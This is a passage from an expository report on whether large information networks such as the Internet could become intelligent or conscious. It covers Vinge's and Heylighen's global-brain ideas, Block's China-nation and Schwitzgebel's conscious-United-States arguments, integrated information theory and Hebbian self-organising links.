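# Emergent intelligence in large information networks: how it could be recognised and what it would know of us

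## What is imagined, and what is being asked?

An information network is a large number of people, machines, animals or programs that affect one another by exchanging signals. Ant colonies, stock exchanges and the Internet are all examples. Since at least the nineteenth century people have wondered whether such a network could become intelligent as a whole, with aims that none of its parts has, and whether anybody inside it would notice.

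Internet traffic drops where the sun sets and picks up where it rises, a rhythm that the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski, in an essay for *Times Higher Education*, compared to our own. Suppose that this daily swing shrinks steadily for ten years, as people find slightly more to do online during the quiet hours. A message from an old colleague appears at the top of the inbox, a search for a soup recipe brings up a lively argument about soup, and a shop on another continent cuts its prices at three in the morning. When a regulator bans night-time discounts, the swing widens for a month and then shrinks again through some other change. A search for a dentist still returns a list of dentists. No engineer asked for level traffic, and no program contains an instruction to produce it.

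The month after the ban matters most. If the trend had stopped when the discounts did, one would attribute it to commerce. But a trend that recovers by new means, and does so again after the next obstacle, starts to look like the pursuit of a goal. Yet users see only search results and messages, and an engineer who inspects any one machine finds it doing its ordinary job. As far as anyone can tell, nothing like this has happened.

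### Where the network ends

What is levelling the traffic in this story depends on where one draws the edge of the network, and there are three common places to draw it.

One can define the network as only its machines, meaning the cables, routers, servers and their programs. People are then part of its surroundings, as weather and prey are part of a fox's, and people's late-night quarrels are something the machines have come to provoke. Films usually take this view. But without people, the machines have had little to do. Sejnowski said that the Internet answers only the questions people think to ask it, and he wondered whether it could one day begin to ask its own.

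The network can also be taken to include its users, so that the man who answers his old colleague at three in the morning is part of it and does some of its work. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote of networks "(and their associated users)", and his best example was Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. He thought that the computer systems of the day would break under their own complexity if the people who ran them could not turn to the Usenet "group mind" for help. This version is easier to believe because it starts with millions of parts that are already intelligent. That also makes it harder to assess, since an observer has to find out whether the whole does anything that its members do not do by themselves.

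The newest candidate is a population of AI agents. These are programs, mostly built around large language models, that accept a task in ordinary language, break it into steps, use other software and write to one another. Such a program is far more capable than a switch in a telephone exchange, and it comes with a task of its own. In the example, the traffic might level out because millions of shopping and scheduling programs strike bargains with each other at off-peak rates, while their owners read only the final receipt. Interest in this version has grown with the number of such programs, and one form of it, the patchwork hypothesis, has general intelligence arriving first as a network of many narrower agents. ("AI agent" is a trade term. Whether a given product is an agent in the stricter sense below depends on how it behaves.)

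### From the telephone exchange to the global brain

In the 1960s Arthur C. Clarke published a short story, "Dial F for Frankenstein", in which technicians discuss the strange things that have happened since satellites connected the world's telephone systems. According to the journalist John Markoff's summary in History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"*, the network behaves like a newborn baby and causes chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems. Tim Berners-Lee, who later invented the World Wide Web, read the story as an adolescent. In Time's *Tim Berners-Lee*, he recalls the premise as "crossing the critical threshold of number of neurons", after which the whole system "started to breathe, think, react autonomously". He warned against taking the Web for a literal global brain, but expected it to have emergent properties that would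 transform society.

Breathing, thinking and reacting autonomously are separate abilities, but in the story as Berners-Lee remembers it, all three emerge together once there are enough connections. Many people have doubted this. *Excerpts from The Spike*, from a book on accelerating technology, flatly denies that the telephone network, even with its billions of switches, will ever "wake up" at some critical density. The same passage allows that artificial intelligence programs on very fast machines might.

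Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, moved the idea from fiction to forecasting. His essay, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, lists four ways in which technology might produce an intelligence greater than the human: computers themselves, large networks together with their users, very close links between a person and a computer, and biological improvement of the brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Of the projects he recommended for combining people with machines, he thought the Internet was moving fastest and might produce such an intelligence first. He also remarked that most people who improve communication tools do not recognise their work as amplifying intelligence. This is about as close as the essay comes to explaining how a whole civilisation could miss the event. He wrote that if networked devices were common enough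 when it happened, it might seem as if human artefacts as a whole "had suddenly wakened".

Vinge offered analogies for this, such as a biologist's picture of all life on Earth as a data processor, but no mechanism. He also described how it might not happen. If a single nerve cell computes far more than most people assume, he reckoned, the hardware of 1993 could be as much as ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Progress might then stall before closing the gap, and no such intelligence would ever emerge.

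The phrase "global brain" comes from the physicist Peter Russell, who used it in 1982. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen (2011) applies it to the network formed by the planet's people and their computers, stores of knowledge and communication links. Like Vinge, he includes the users as part of the system. Heylighen describes this network as making decisions, solving problems and learning without any person, organisation or machine controlling it.

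He sorts the forerunners of the idea into three families, which agree on little about what the whole is supposed to have. They have used much the same name for a living body, a reference work and a mind with experiences. Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher, held that a society is an organism because it grows and its parts come to depend more and more on one another. But he denied that it has any central organ of feeling, since its consciousness is spread among its members. In 1938 H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", by which he meant a permanent encyclopaedia with a large staff to keep it current. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected a "super-consciousness" in which the Earth would become a single thinking envelope.

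Heylighen criticises the idea that numbers alone would produce a new level of organisation. The complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress had argued that systems tend to jump to such a level once they have enough parts in fast enough contact, and noted that the human population was approaching ten billion, about the number of nerve cells in a brain. By 2011 the usual estimate for the brain was 100 billion, so the numbers no longer matched. Heylighen also thought the comparison a "coarse analogy" that left open precisely how and why a new level would emerge. His own answer draws on evolutionary theory and cybernetics (the study of control and communication), but he still concluded that humanity cannot yet count as a superorganism.

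After meeting in 1996, Heylighen and the mathematician Ben Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group, a forum for people who worked on these questions. Goertzel set out a more hands-on scheme in his 2001 book *Creating Internet Intelligence*. He thought someone could build a humanlike mind by running a program on a large bank of servers, but he did not expect one to arise from the net by itself. The program would read much of what is on the net and write back into it by posting to mailing lists, making web pages, and buying and selling. It would serve as a centre around which the rest could become more coherent, without needing to control everything. Unlike in Clarke's story, whoever switched the mind on would know about it from the start.

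People imagined programs talking among themselves before such programs existed. In *Communications in the Second Century of the Telephone*, Clarke (1977) predicted a pocket secretary that would combine telephone, calculator and data bank, and would in time develop a personality. He then recalled a scene from Stanislaw Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* in which a group of women sit in complete silence while the computers in their handbags gossip happily with one another. Someone who hands over her correspondence to an AI agent today is in much the same position as Lem's women, though she could usually read the messages if she wanted to.

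### Six words that come apart

Much of the disagreement in this history is about words, and six of them need fixing.

*Intelligence* is the capacity to reach goals in many different circumstances. A fox that gets into the henhouse by the door, and then by the roof once the farmer has mended the door, has some intelligence, whether or not it feels anything. An *agent* is a system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as choosing actions to reach a goal. For example, someone who bids against an automatic bidding program without knowing its code can best predict its bids by assuming that it is trying to get the lot as cheaply as possible. *Consciousness* is having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the system. The pain of a toothache is an experience, unlike the cavity that causes it.

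In this report, *knowledge* is correct information that a system holds in a form it can act on. A night porter who knows that some guests are still out, for example, leaves the front door unlocked. *Understanding* also requires a grasp of how things depend on one another, good enough to explain them and to work out what would follow if they were different. A sailor with a tide table knows when the harbour will fill, but someone who understands tides can also say how the table would change if the moon were closer. A property is *emergent* if the whole has it because of how the parts interact, and no part has it alone. For example, a traffic jam can creep backwards along a road while every car in it moves forwards.

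A system can have one of these without the next. A library may own every book ever printed about fire and hold far more information than any of its readers, but it does nothing with that information, even when the building is burning. On the definition above, it therefore does not know what its books contain. Wells's world brain would have been a library of this kind. A thermostat holds almost no information but acts on all of it, switching the boiler on and off to keep a room at twenty degrees. If someone puts a candle under it, the room goes cold, because nothing in the device represents the difference between a warm sensor and a warm room. It therefore regulates the temperature without understanding it. One could call the thermostat a minimal agent, but the rule "on when cold, off when warm" predicts its behaviour just as well as a description of its goals would.

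Consciousness is also separable from the others. A newborn baby presumably has experiences but can reach very few goals. The bidding program reaches its goal all day, but hardly anyone thinks it feels pleasure when it wins.

Sejnowski observed that the Internet's stored data and capacity for communication were coming within reach of the brain's, and that it regulates itself by choosing routes for each packet of data as conditions change. Neither fact shows that the Internet is an agent. A library stores information and a thermostat regulates temperature, but a very large system that did both would still only do what people asked of it.

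The network that levels its own traffic is a better candidate. If the swing in traffic kept shrinking despite many different obstacles, that would be evidence of intelligence and agency, but hardly any evidence of consciousness. The phrase "wake up" is misleading here. Vinge used it for the arrival of a superhumanly intelligent entity, but when a person wakes, experience returns, so a reader who accepts the intelligence may also assume the experience without an argument for it. Kelly (2011), in *The Search for Internet Intelligence*, more carefully suggested looking first for a global organism, then for intelligence, and only then for consciousness.

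### The questions in order

The first question is whether such a mind is possible. The parts of the imagined network are thousands of kilometres apart, and some of them are people with minds of their own. If a mind needs a single living body, or cannot have other minds among its parts, the inquiry into consciousness ends there, but the levelling of the traffic would still need an explanation.

If a network can become intelligent, it might do so by passing some threshold number of connections, as Clarke's does, or because someone builds it to, as with Goertzel's. The most interesting case lies between these, where people design every part for some ordinary purpose but nobody designs the goal of the whole. Something would have to keep that goal stable while the parts did their separate jobs, and we couldn't identify it by counting connections.

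The network already carries the messages of billions of intelligent people, so signs of intelligence in its traffic do not by themselves show that the network is intelligent. If traffic stays level day and night, an emergent agent could be managing it, or several thousand companies could each be moving their transfers to the night, when bandwidth is cheap. An ordinary user could not tell which, and perhaps an engineer could not either.

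What the network would know is a separate question from whether it exists. The imagined network responds to when people are awake. It contains records of when each person puts down the phone, what they searched for beforehand and whom they wrote to last. But these records are on different machines with different owners, and it is not obvious that the network as a whole knows something just because its parts could infer it by combining their records.

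Understanding is the hardest of the five. The network could predict to the minute when a woman in Lisbon will stop answering messages without having any concept of sleep. In a passage that Heylighen quotes, Edgar Allan Poe imagined the Earth as one vast sentient being, aware of us as we are aware of the tiny creatures that infest the brain. He thought that we would be ignorant of the being too, and would take it for lifeless matter. The people who repair the network are a hard test of his guess, because it depends on them entirely. When a technician splices a broken sea-floor cable, traffic returns to that route. A network could register the return, and even come to rely on it, without representing the ship or somebody on it who was cold and wanted to go home.

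## Could a mind be made of scattered parts?

The network that levels its own traffic would have scattered parts, and some of them might be people. To test whether either fact rules out a mind, philosophers imagine a system made of people, limbs or insects, give it whatever behaviour they like, and ask whether it still lacks anything. The reader is meant to find that it lacks understanding in some cases and experience in others.

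### A stadium that translates Portuguese

The oldest of these cases is Dneprov's Soviet science fiction story *The Game* (1961), in which fourteen hundred young mathematicians sit in numbered rectangles on the grass of Lenin Stadium. Professor Zarubin gives binary numbers to the man at the starting point, who passes each one right, left or back depending on its opening digits. Everyone further along follows a similarly simple rule. The narrator tells the girl in front of him only the first four digits of each number he receives. By the third hour he has handled at least seventy numbers. It is very hot, and the girl has had enough and walks out.

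The next day Zarubin asks who speaks Portuguese, and nobody does. He reads out a Portuguese sentence and the Russian translation that the delegates produced together. The translation is correct except for its last word, which is "ekkedt" instead of "effort", presumably because of the student who left. The delegates had acted as the parts of a Ural, a Soviet computer. The Georgian delegation held the program, the Ukrainians the rules of grammar and the Russians the dictionary.

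Zarubin takes this to prove that machines cannot think. Fourteen hundred people carried out a translation without any of them knowing it, so he argues that a device whose valves and magnets cannot think at all could not know what it was doing either. A delegate called Golovin objects that nobody expects a single nerve cell to have thoughts, since a thought is the joint product of many cells. Zarubin asks whether the air was then full of "machine superthoughts" that none of the participants could conceive. Golovin sits down, and the congress ends in applause.

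Zarubin makes the idea sound silly without giving a reason against it. His inference would rule out thought in brains as well as in computers, because no nerve cell knows Russian. The story supports a narrower conclusion, that people can take part for hours in a process with a definite result and have no idea what it is. When Zarubin asks them, some guess that it was a test of attention.

The dispute is about thought and understanding, not experience. John Searle later raised a similar worry with the Chinese room, which has one man in a single room. The stadium also has little intelligence. It translates one sentence with a program that Zarubin wrote, and when a student goes home, it does not find another way to the right word, whereas the network in the traffic example would.

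### A nation that runs one person's mind

Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on how a system's parts are organised, whatever they are made of. For a functionalist, pain is the state that is caused by damage to the skin and that causes worry and a cry of "ouch". In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block attacked a strict version of this view that describes a mind by a machine table. The table lists what the system does next and which state it moves to, for each state it can be in and each input it can receive.

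Block gives the small example of a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. In its resting state, a nickel only moves it to a second state. In that state another nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to rest. These rules form a table that doesn't specify what the machine is made of, so anything that follows it counts as the same machine. The functionalist makes the same kind of claim about a human being, whose table would be vastly longer.

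Block then supposes that the government of China agrees to run the table of one human being for an hour. Each of a billion citizens gets a two-way radio and a single entry of the table. Satellites display a letter that stands for the current state and that everyone in the country can see. When the letter is G and a particular signal arrives from an artificial body, the citizen with that entry sends a signal that moves the body, and changes the letter to M. Most citizens hardly ever have anything to do. (In many retellings each citizen imitates a nerve cell, which is a different arrangement and, as it turns out, a far more economical one.)

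If this version of functionalism is true, the nation and its artificial body have, for that hour, every mental state the person has, such as a toothache. Block finds this absurd. He doubts that the system has any mental states, especially conscious experiences. The case is mainly about consciousness, because the system is intelligent by construction: the body is set up to behave as the person would. Block is also more willing to attribute memory and belief to a system than experience. If a system copied the actual steps of human psychology, and not only its outward pattern, he thinks there would be good reason to say that it remembers things, but no reason to say that it feels anything.

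Block answers the objection that a billion people with radios would be too slow to hold a conversation by suggesting that we might one day meet intelligent beings whom we could follow only by time-lapse photography, and who had to slow down their films of us. He also has to say where his system ends. A flood on the Yangtze would disturb the citizens and wreck the simulation, but the system would not perceive it, because Block counts only signals in the artificial body as inputs. If he drew the boundary elsewhere, the same billion people would make up a different machine. Anyone who wants to say what the Internet perceives must also decide what counts as an input.

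Paul and Patricia Churchland challenged the argument's arithmetic. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports their estimate that an adequate table for a human mind would need at least 10^30,000,000 people. The table needs entries for every overall state, and the number of states multiplies with each added part. A hundred million on-off switches have about that many joint settings. Nobody can picture a crowd of this size, so the intuition that it would have no experiences is weak evidence. The estimate is less of a problem for the version with one person per nerve cell, which would need about a hundred billion people, roughly a dozen times the world's population.

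Block admits that intuition is weak evidence here, and that a brain, a "hunk of quivering gray stuff", looks no more suitable for experience than a crowd does. But each of us knows that at least one brain has experiences, and nobody knows that a crowd does. Block adds that when the artificial body screams, the best explanation is that its builders designed it to scream as we do. This second reason for doubt would not apply to a network that developed without imitating anyone, though such a network might not do anything like screaming that we would need to explain.

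### Squids, mammoths and the United States

Materialism is the view that everything about us, including experience, comes from matter organised in the right way. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2014) argues that materialists should accept that a mind can have scattered parts. He begins his argument with two invented species.

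In one thought experiment, supersquids live in the oceans of a planet around Sirius. Each has a head, which mostly houses digestive and reproductive organs, and a thousand tentacles, which hold most of its brain. Its nerves carry light instead of slow chemical pulses. The tentacles evolved to be detachable, and a squid can send them across the sea while they keep exchanging signals on that squid's own wavelength, so its thinking is hardly disturbed. A squid that loses too many limbs at once loses some of its memory. Supersquids write philosophy, and one of them knows English well enough to pass for human in conversation. If such an animal is conscious while its limbs are attached, it is hard to see why its experience should stop when they detach.

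The imaginary Antarean antheads look like woolly mammoths and act much like people, except that they take about ten times as long to think. They settle on Earth, join companies, hold political office and marry. Their heads and humps contain ten million insects, each less than a millimetre long with its own nervous system, and the interactions among these insects produce everything an anthead does. Antheads love Shakespeare, though no single insect knows anything about him. When a body is too badly hurt, the insects move to a new one, and the anthead can later report what it was thinking during the move.

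Schwitzgebel stipulates that these creatures are intelligent and argues that they are conscious. He uses the squids to argue that gaps between the parts do not matter (he calls the contrary prejudice "contiguism", by analogy with racism), and the antheads to argue that the parts can themselves be animals.

Most materialists think that rabbits are conscious. If they are right, consciousness does not take much intelligence, and a scattered creature no cleverer than a rabbit could be conscious too. The United States is a scattered thing with people among its parts. It also seems to have the features that materialists say make brains special, such as handling a great deal of information, responding flexibly to its surroundings in pursuit of goals, and representing itself. If these features are enough to make a rabbit conscious, they should be enough for a nation. So if materialism is true, the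 United States probably has a stream of experience in addition to those of its citizens.

Schwitzgebel compares the information passing between Americans with the connections in a brain. A brain has about 10^11 nerve cells with about 10^3 connections each, or 10^14 in total. The United States has only about 3 × 10^8 people, but a human eye has about 10^8 light-sensitive cells, and Americans spend most of their time looking at things that people have made or arranged. If 1/300 of this stimulation counts as information passing between people, the total is 3 × 10^8 × 10^8 ÷ 300, or 10^14 again. He also estimates that if one American in 300 is watching Internet video at a megabit per second, this alone moves 10^12 bits per second between people.

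The match is less impressive than it looks, because the fraction of 1/300 is a guess and neighbouring cells in an eye mostly respond to the same patch of wall. Some of the links may also run only one way, as when a person sees a wall that someone else painted thirty years ago. Schwitzgebel grants that very little of this information gets past people's attention, but thinks much the same is true of information passing between nerve cells. He also grants that quantity is not enough, since an enormous download would presumably not be conscious. Nor is a huge number of nerve cells needed if mice are conscious, since they have fewer than 10^8. The figure of 10^14 is best taken as an answer to anyone who thinks a nation obviously has too few connections to be conscious.

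The argument rests more heavily on how the United States is organised. After Al Qaeda struck New York, the country responded through many branches of government and through its population. Its army goes around mountains. It monitors space for asteroids, counts its people through the Census Bureau and announces its positions through the State Department. It can readily report some of its internal states, such as who has just won an election, but not others, such as how many foreign spies have got into the CIA. Schwitzgebel answers the objection that a nation is not an organism by saying that we can imagine conscious androids, which are not organisms either. He adds that nations feed and defend themselves, and reproduce by splitting, as Great Britain did when it produced the United States.

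Some of Schwitzgebel's colleagues took the idea of a conscious United States more seriously than he expected. In *An Objection to Group Consciousness Suggested by David Chalmers*, Schwitzgebel (2014) says that he wrote to various prominent materialists, and that about half of those who replied did not rule it out. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel (2016) tentatively includes the residents and their artefacts, especially computers, in the entity he has in mind, but leaves out the terrain and the unharvested crops. That entity is close to an information network that includes its users and ends at a national border.

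### Minds inside minds

The quickest way to block the argument is to rule that conscious beings cannot have conscious parts. Hilary Putnam, an early functionalist, adopted a rule like this in the 1960s, holding that no organism that can feel pain is made of parts that can each feel pain. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single being that feels pain, and gave no further argument.

Block points out that a strict rule against conscious parts would deny pain to pregnant women. He narrows the rule to forbid only conscious parts that play a crucial role in organising the whole, but still finds it wrong. He imagines people much smaller than an electron who fly ships the size of our elementary particles so as to imitate ordinary matter. A colonist who ate food grown from this matter would consist mainly of it within a few years. Her nerve cells would work exactly as before, and Block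 sees no reason to think that she would feel any less. This is consistent with his doubts about whether the nation of China would have a mind, because the tiny crews change only the physics underneath her nerve cells, whereas the citizens replace the nerve cells.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has a similar rule in his integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness arises wherever a system integrates information. Under his exclusion postulate, when one such system lies inside another, only the one that integrates the most information is conscious. He defends this by Occam's razor, the advice not to assume more things than one needs, and because it seems absurd that a new mind would arise whenever two people talk. But as Schwitzgebel notes, the theory already gives a photodiode one bit's worth of consciousness, so Tononi can't easily reject a conclusion for seeming absurd.

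Schwitzgebel's main objection to the exclusion postulate is a thought experiment in which a country votes on more and more measures at once, in a way that makes the electorate as a whole integrate slightly more information with every ballot. While the electorate integrates less information than a voter's brain, the voters are conscious and the electorate is not. When one more ballot raises the electorate above that level, the postulate implies that only the electorate is conscious, so all the voters lose consciousness at the same moment. Nobody notices, because the voters still argue about the results and say they are conscious if asked.

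Schwitzgebel needs only a possible election, though a defender of the theory can fairly object that no real one comes near this, because ballots flow into a count and hardly anything flows back. The defender can also accept Schwitzgebel's conclusion, but must then believe that his own experience could depend on what other people send by post.

François Kammerer's 2015 rule is more careful, and Schwitzgebel says he has not met a better defence of the idea. Under this rule, a whole lacks experience if its seemingly conscious behaviour depends on parts that must consciously think about the whole to do their jobs. Schwitzgebel compares a car and its driver. The two together avoid pedestrians, but only because someone inside is steering, and nobody supposes that the pair has a further mind. In the same way, the United States acts as it does because generals, diplomats and voters have views about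 what it should do. The antheads still count as conscious, because no insect needs to think about the mammoth.

Schwitzgebel replies with the case of Leo, who manages video feeds from a sector of the Tonga Trench and so helps a conscious group to see it. On Monday Leo does not know that the group exists. On Tuesday he finds out and carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and about to stop work, but he continues out of duty when he reflects that the group would otherwise lose sight of the sector. Only his thought about the group now keeps him working, so on one reading of Kammerer's rule the group loses its visual experience of the trench until Leo feels better on Thursday. Yet the feeds have been the same all week, and so has everything the group says and does. Kammerer could set a higher standard for when a job requires such a thought. But functionalists hold that any task breaks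 down into steps too simple to require consciousness, so if the standard were too high, the rule would exclude nothing.

Kammerer justifies the rule by arguing that we should not attribute experiences to a whole when the minds of its parts already explain what it does. Schwitzgebel points out that cells arguably explain what a person does, yet nobody concludes that people feel nothing. Explaining behaviour in terms of the whole is also often simpler. For example, saying that an army landed at a certain spot because it had the clearest path to the capital from there is much simpler than describing every private's motives.

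Kammerer's rule gives a reason to deny experience to the United States, because its citizens think about the country constantly. Oddly, it gives no clear reason to deny experience to a network that nobody has recognised as intelligent. The network's users play their part by writing to old colleagues and looking for soup recipes, without thinking about the whole. Its engineers do think about the network, but as equipment rather than as something with aims of its own.

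### Integrated information in a network of computers

We can only guess what most theories of consciousness imply for a computer network. Integrated information theory has a definite test, though nobody can carry it out on a system that large. Roughly, the test is to find the cut through the system that would make the least difference to how its parts affect one another, and to measure that difference. If a cut would make no difference, the two sides are already separate systems. A system in which influence runs only from input to output scores zero, however clever its output is.

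The parts in question are physical, such as transistors and wires, and software matters only through what it makes them do. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch have therefore argued that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no experience even if it simulated a human brain perfectly. On this view, a network's behaviour, including any tendency to even out its own traffic, is no guide to whether it feels anything.

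When the theory is applied to the Internet, the comparison depends on whether the users count as parts of the network. If they do, the exclusion postulate compares the whole network with each person's brain. A brain is densely connected internally and sends the rest of the network only a trickle of words and clicks, so it is presumably more integrated than the whole, in which case the users are conscious and the network is not. The same goes for the mathematicians in the stadium and for Block's billion citizens. If only the machines count, the network has to be more integrated only than the chips inside it, which is a lower bar. But the links between computers are thin compared with those inside each one, and cutting them would leave most of what the machines do intact. So the answer is probably still no, and would probably remain no if the network grew a thousand times larger with the same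 kind of wiring. Denser wiring, with influence running both ways, could change the answer. If the users were part of the network when that happened, they would be in the position of Schwitzgebel's voters.

### Timing and borrowed meaning

The remaining objections apply whether or not the parts have minds of their own. The philosopher Andy Clark argued in 2009 that consciousness probably stays in the head, because it requires fast, high-bandwidth synchrony among nerve cells, and nothing currently links a brain to its surroundings that way. Schwitzgebel applied this argument to nations and answered it with another alien example. If we met planet-sized beings whose thoughts took hours to cross from one part to another, but who otherwise behaved as we do, he thinks it would be hard to justify calling them unconscious because of the delay.

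The squids don't support him on this point, because he gave them nerves that signal with light specifically so that their scattered limbs could stay synchronised. A reader can accept that the squids have minds and still deny that a nation communicating by post and television has one. For a computer network, the difficulty is distance. Light in a glass fibre takes about a tenth of a second to travel halfway round the Earth, while nerve cells at their peak rates fire every few milliseconds. A mind that needed the brain's timing could spread over a city, perhaps over a small country, but not across an ocean.

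Fred Dretske objected, in correspondence with Schwitzgebel, that a conscious being must have natural representations, which do not depend on anyone else's mind, whereas a nation's are conventional. A column of mercury represents the temperature conventionally, because people use it as a thermometer. The official American position on Iran likewise depends on the minds of officials. Schwitzgebel replies that the officials are parts of the nation, as the insects are parts of an anthead, rather than outsiders interpreting it, so the meaning arises within the nation itself.

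This reply works only for a network that includes people. If the network consists of cables and machines, Dretske's objection returns, because a medical record on a server is about a patient only as long as doctors write and read it that way. If the network includes people, the rules against nested minds apply instead. Anyone who believes that the Internet is conscious therefore has one of these two problems, depending on whether she counts its users as part of it. A possible exception is a pattern across the machines that came to track the daily swing in traffic, if nobody had put it there or knew how to read it, because its meaning would not come from its users.

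Daniel Dennett's objection was more practical. He argued that the United States differs so much from a person, in what it does and how it works, that calling it conscious misleads people even if it is not strictly false. Schwitzgebel replies that the nation does more than Dennett allows, but he is cautious about what its experience would be like. An angry nation can muster its armies and enforce an embargo, but it cannot feel blood rush to its head, and he does not claim to know what, if anything, enforcing an embargo feels like. This concedes much of Dennett's point, because we can then conclude little else about a nation from calling it conscious. David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that the people in a nation do nearly all of the thinking and the connections between them do very little, which matters as much for intelligence as for experience.

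A materialist can still deny that the United States is conscious. She might say that nobody is conscious, or that only creatures with language are. The language requirement would exclude babies and dogs but may not exclude the United States, which issues statements. She might also insist that consciousness requires nerve cells or something like them. Schwitzgebel takes Block and Searle to hold this view, and complains that neither explains which feature of nerve cells matters. The best-developed answers involve integrating information and monitoring oneself, and he thinks the United States does both.

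His case is strongest as a challenge of this kind. He shows that it is surprisingly hard to say why a nation has no experiences without also excluding some creature we would want to include. He has not shown that any nation or network has experiences, and he says he is not sure whether he has done more than raise this difficulty.

### What depends on the answer morally

Schwitzgebel ends by asking whether Exxon-Mobil or an aircraft carrier would be conscious too, and whether such things would have rights. He worries about these questions and does not know the answers.

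Shutting down half of a network matters only because of the people who rely on it, unless the network has experiences. In that case the shutdown might also be bad for the network, though a being whose experiences were never pleasant or unpleasant would be hard to harm. Intelligence would not show that a network had pleasant or unpleasant experiences, since it could pursue a goal without minding if it failed. An engineer who wanted to spare the network pain could not tell whether heavy traffic hurt it, pleased it or felt like nothing.

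If networks can have experiences, the people inside them may have duties that they never agreed to. On Wednesday Leo is unwell and wants to stop, but he keeps the feeds running for the sake of the group. Perhaps he ought to, but nobody has a method for weighing the group's sight against his rest. On Tononi's theory the conflict could be far worse, because a network that became conscious as a whole would extinguish the experience of everyone within it. This would be a moral catastrophe that nobody could detect from people's behaviour.

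We could err by denying moral standing to a being made of scattered parts, or by granting it too readily. If a surgeon opened an anthead's skull and found insects, few people would think its marriage was void, and a rule that denied it all standing because of what it is made of would look like bigotry. But a company or government that could claim to suffer would have a new argument against anyone who wanted to break it up, and those people certainly do have experiences.

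### What the cases take for granted

At most, these thought experiments show that a scattered mind is possible and that some reasons for denying one are bad. They cannot show that any particular network has a mind, because each author stipulates the behaviour in advance. Block supplies the table, and Schwitzgebel tells us that each squid still controls its own roaming limbs. Someone watching from a boat would not be told this, and would have to work out whether the tentacles in a stretch of sea belonged to one animal, several animals whose limbs had mingled, or many small animals that happened to be hunting in the same place.

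The United States is real, but the argument that it is conscious also relies on describing it as a single agent. "The United States invaded Iraq" has one subject, and anyone who accepts it as the description of what happened has already accepted that one thing acted. We could also describe the same events, at greater length, in terms of officials, soldiers and voters. Nobody yet describes the Internet as a single agent. An observer who proposed to say that it wanted level traffic would first need evidence of a single goal.

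The cases also leave out how such an organisation could come about. The supersquids evolved theirs over a long time because limbs that could hunt on their own gave them an advantage. The stadium took a whole Saturday to arrange, even with a professor who knew exactly what he wanted it to do.

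## Could a network become intelligent without being designed to?

The Internet has no Professor Zarubin with a plan for the whole, and it has not had the supersquids' long evolution. A popular reply is that it needs neither, because it is big enough. Kelly made a version of this argument in *The Search for Internet Intelligence*, comparing links between web pages to synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) and the web's transistors to nerve cells. By his rough calculation, the web was about as complex as a human brain.

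Even if he was right, having as many parts and connections as a brain would not be enough to produce a mind. A man who died a minute ago has as many nerve cells and synapses as he had when he was alive. If a surgeon could cut every connection in a living brain and rejoin the ends at random, both totals would stay the same, but presumably there would be no mind left. Kelly himself concedes that "complexity alone does not a mind make". He says that, for all the calculation shows, the Internet might be a "mega-toaster", an enormous machine that carries out its procedures without ever surprising anyone.

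In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a simple model of memory in which all the units are identical and only the strengths of the connections between them differ. One such network can store several pictures and restore any of them from a fragment, while another with just as many units and connections stores nothing. For the Internet to become intelligent without a designer, something else would have to arrange its links.

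### Links that strengthen with use

People who cut across a lawn wear a path, and the path leads more people to cut across at the same place. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the brain learns in a similar way, because the connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when both are active together. The usual formula is

Δw_ij = η · x_i · x_j

Here x_i and x_j are the activity levels of two units, w_ij is the strength of the connection between them, and Δw_ij is the change in that strength. The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets how fast the strength changes.

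Suppose a town's website has four pages, for umbrellas, taxis, soup and ice cream. A page counts as +1 when it is busy and −1 when it is quiet. The connections between pages all start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.1. On a wet day the first three pages are busy and the ice cream page is quiet. The connection between umbrellas and taxis changes by 0.1 × 1 × 1, or +0.1, and the one between umbrellas and ice cream changes by 0.1 × 1 × (−1), or −0.1. On a dry day all four pages swap states, but the products stay the same, so each connection changes just as it does on a wet day. After ten days, whether wet or dry, umbrellas, taxis and soup have connections of +1 with one another, and each has a connection of −1 with ice cream.

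Once the connections steer visitors, a page becomes busy if the other pages' states, each multiplied by the strength of its connection, add up to more than zero, and quiet if they add up to less. Suppose a newspaper praises the umbrella shop on a dry day and the shop's page becomes busy. If the other three pages start at zero, the taxi page receives 1 × 1 from the umbrella page and becomes busy. The soup page also becomes busy, and the ice cream page goes quiet. The site has reproduced the pattern of a wet day from the state of one page, although nobody entered a link between umbrellas and taxis and no page mentions rain.

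Power, Watson and colleagues (2015) call this effect "correlation becomes causation" in *What can ecosystems learn?*. Umbrellas and taxis were once busy at the same time only because of the rain, but now one makes the other busy. A larger network can store several patterns without overwriting earlier ones, because it stores how pairs of units correlate, rather than the state of each unit. Each stored pattern is an *attractor*, a state the network settles into from many different starting points.

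The rule needs no teacher or view of the whole network, since each connection depends only on the two units it joins. This makes it a plausible way for a network to organise itself, but the network would learn whatever happens often, good or bad. If users panicked every Monday, it would learn that pattern too. Szirtes, Palotai and Lőrincz, in *HebbNets*, fed networks of this kind only random noise, and the rule still produced organised wiring, including "small worlds" in which a few steps lead from any unit to any other. Brain-like wiring on the Internet would therefore not show that the network had learned anything.

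### A web of 150 nouns

Links on the Web of the 1990s did not strengthen with use. Once an author put a link on a page, it stayed the same however many people followed it. In *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks* (1996), Bollen and Heylighen of the Free University of Brussels complained that the Web evolved but did not adapt, because it had no means of correcting its own errors. They built a small web that adapted to its users by strengthening the links they followed.

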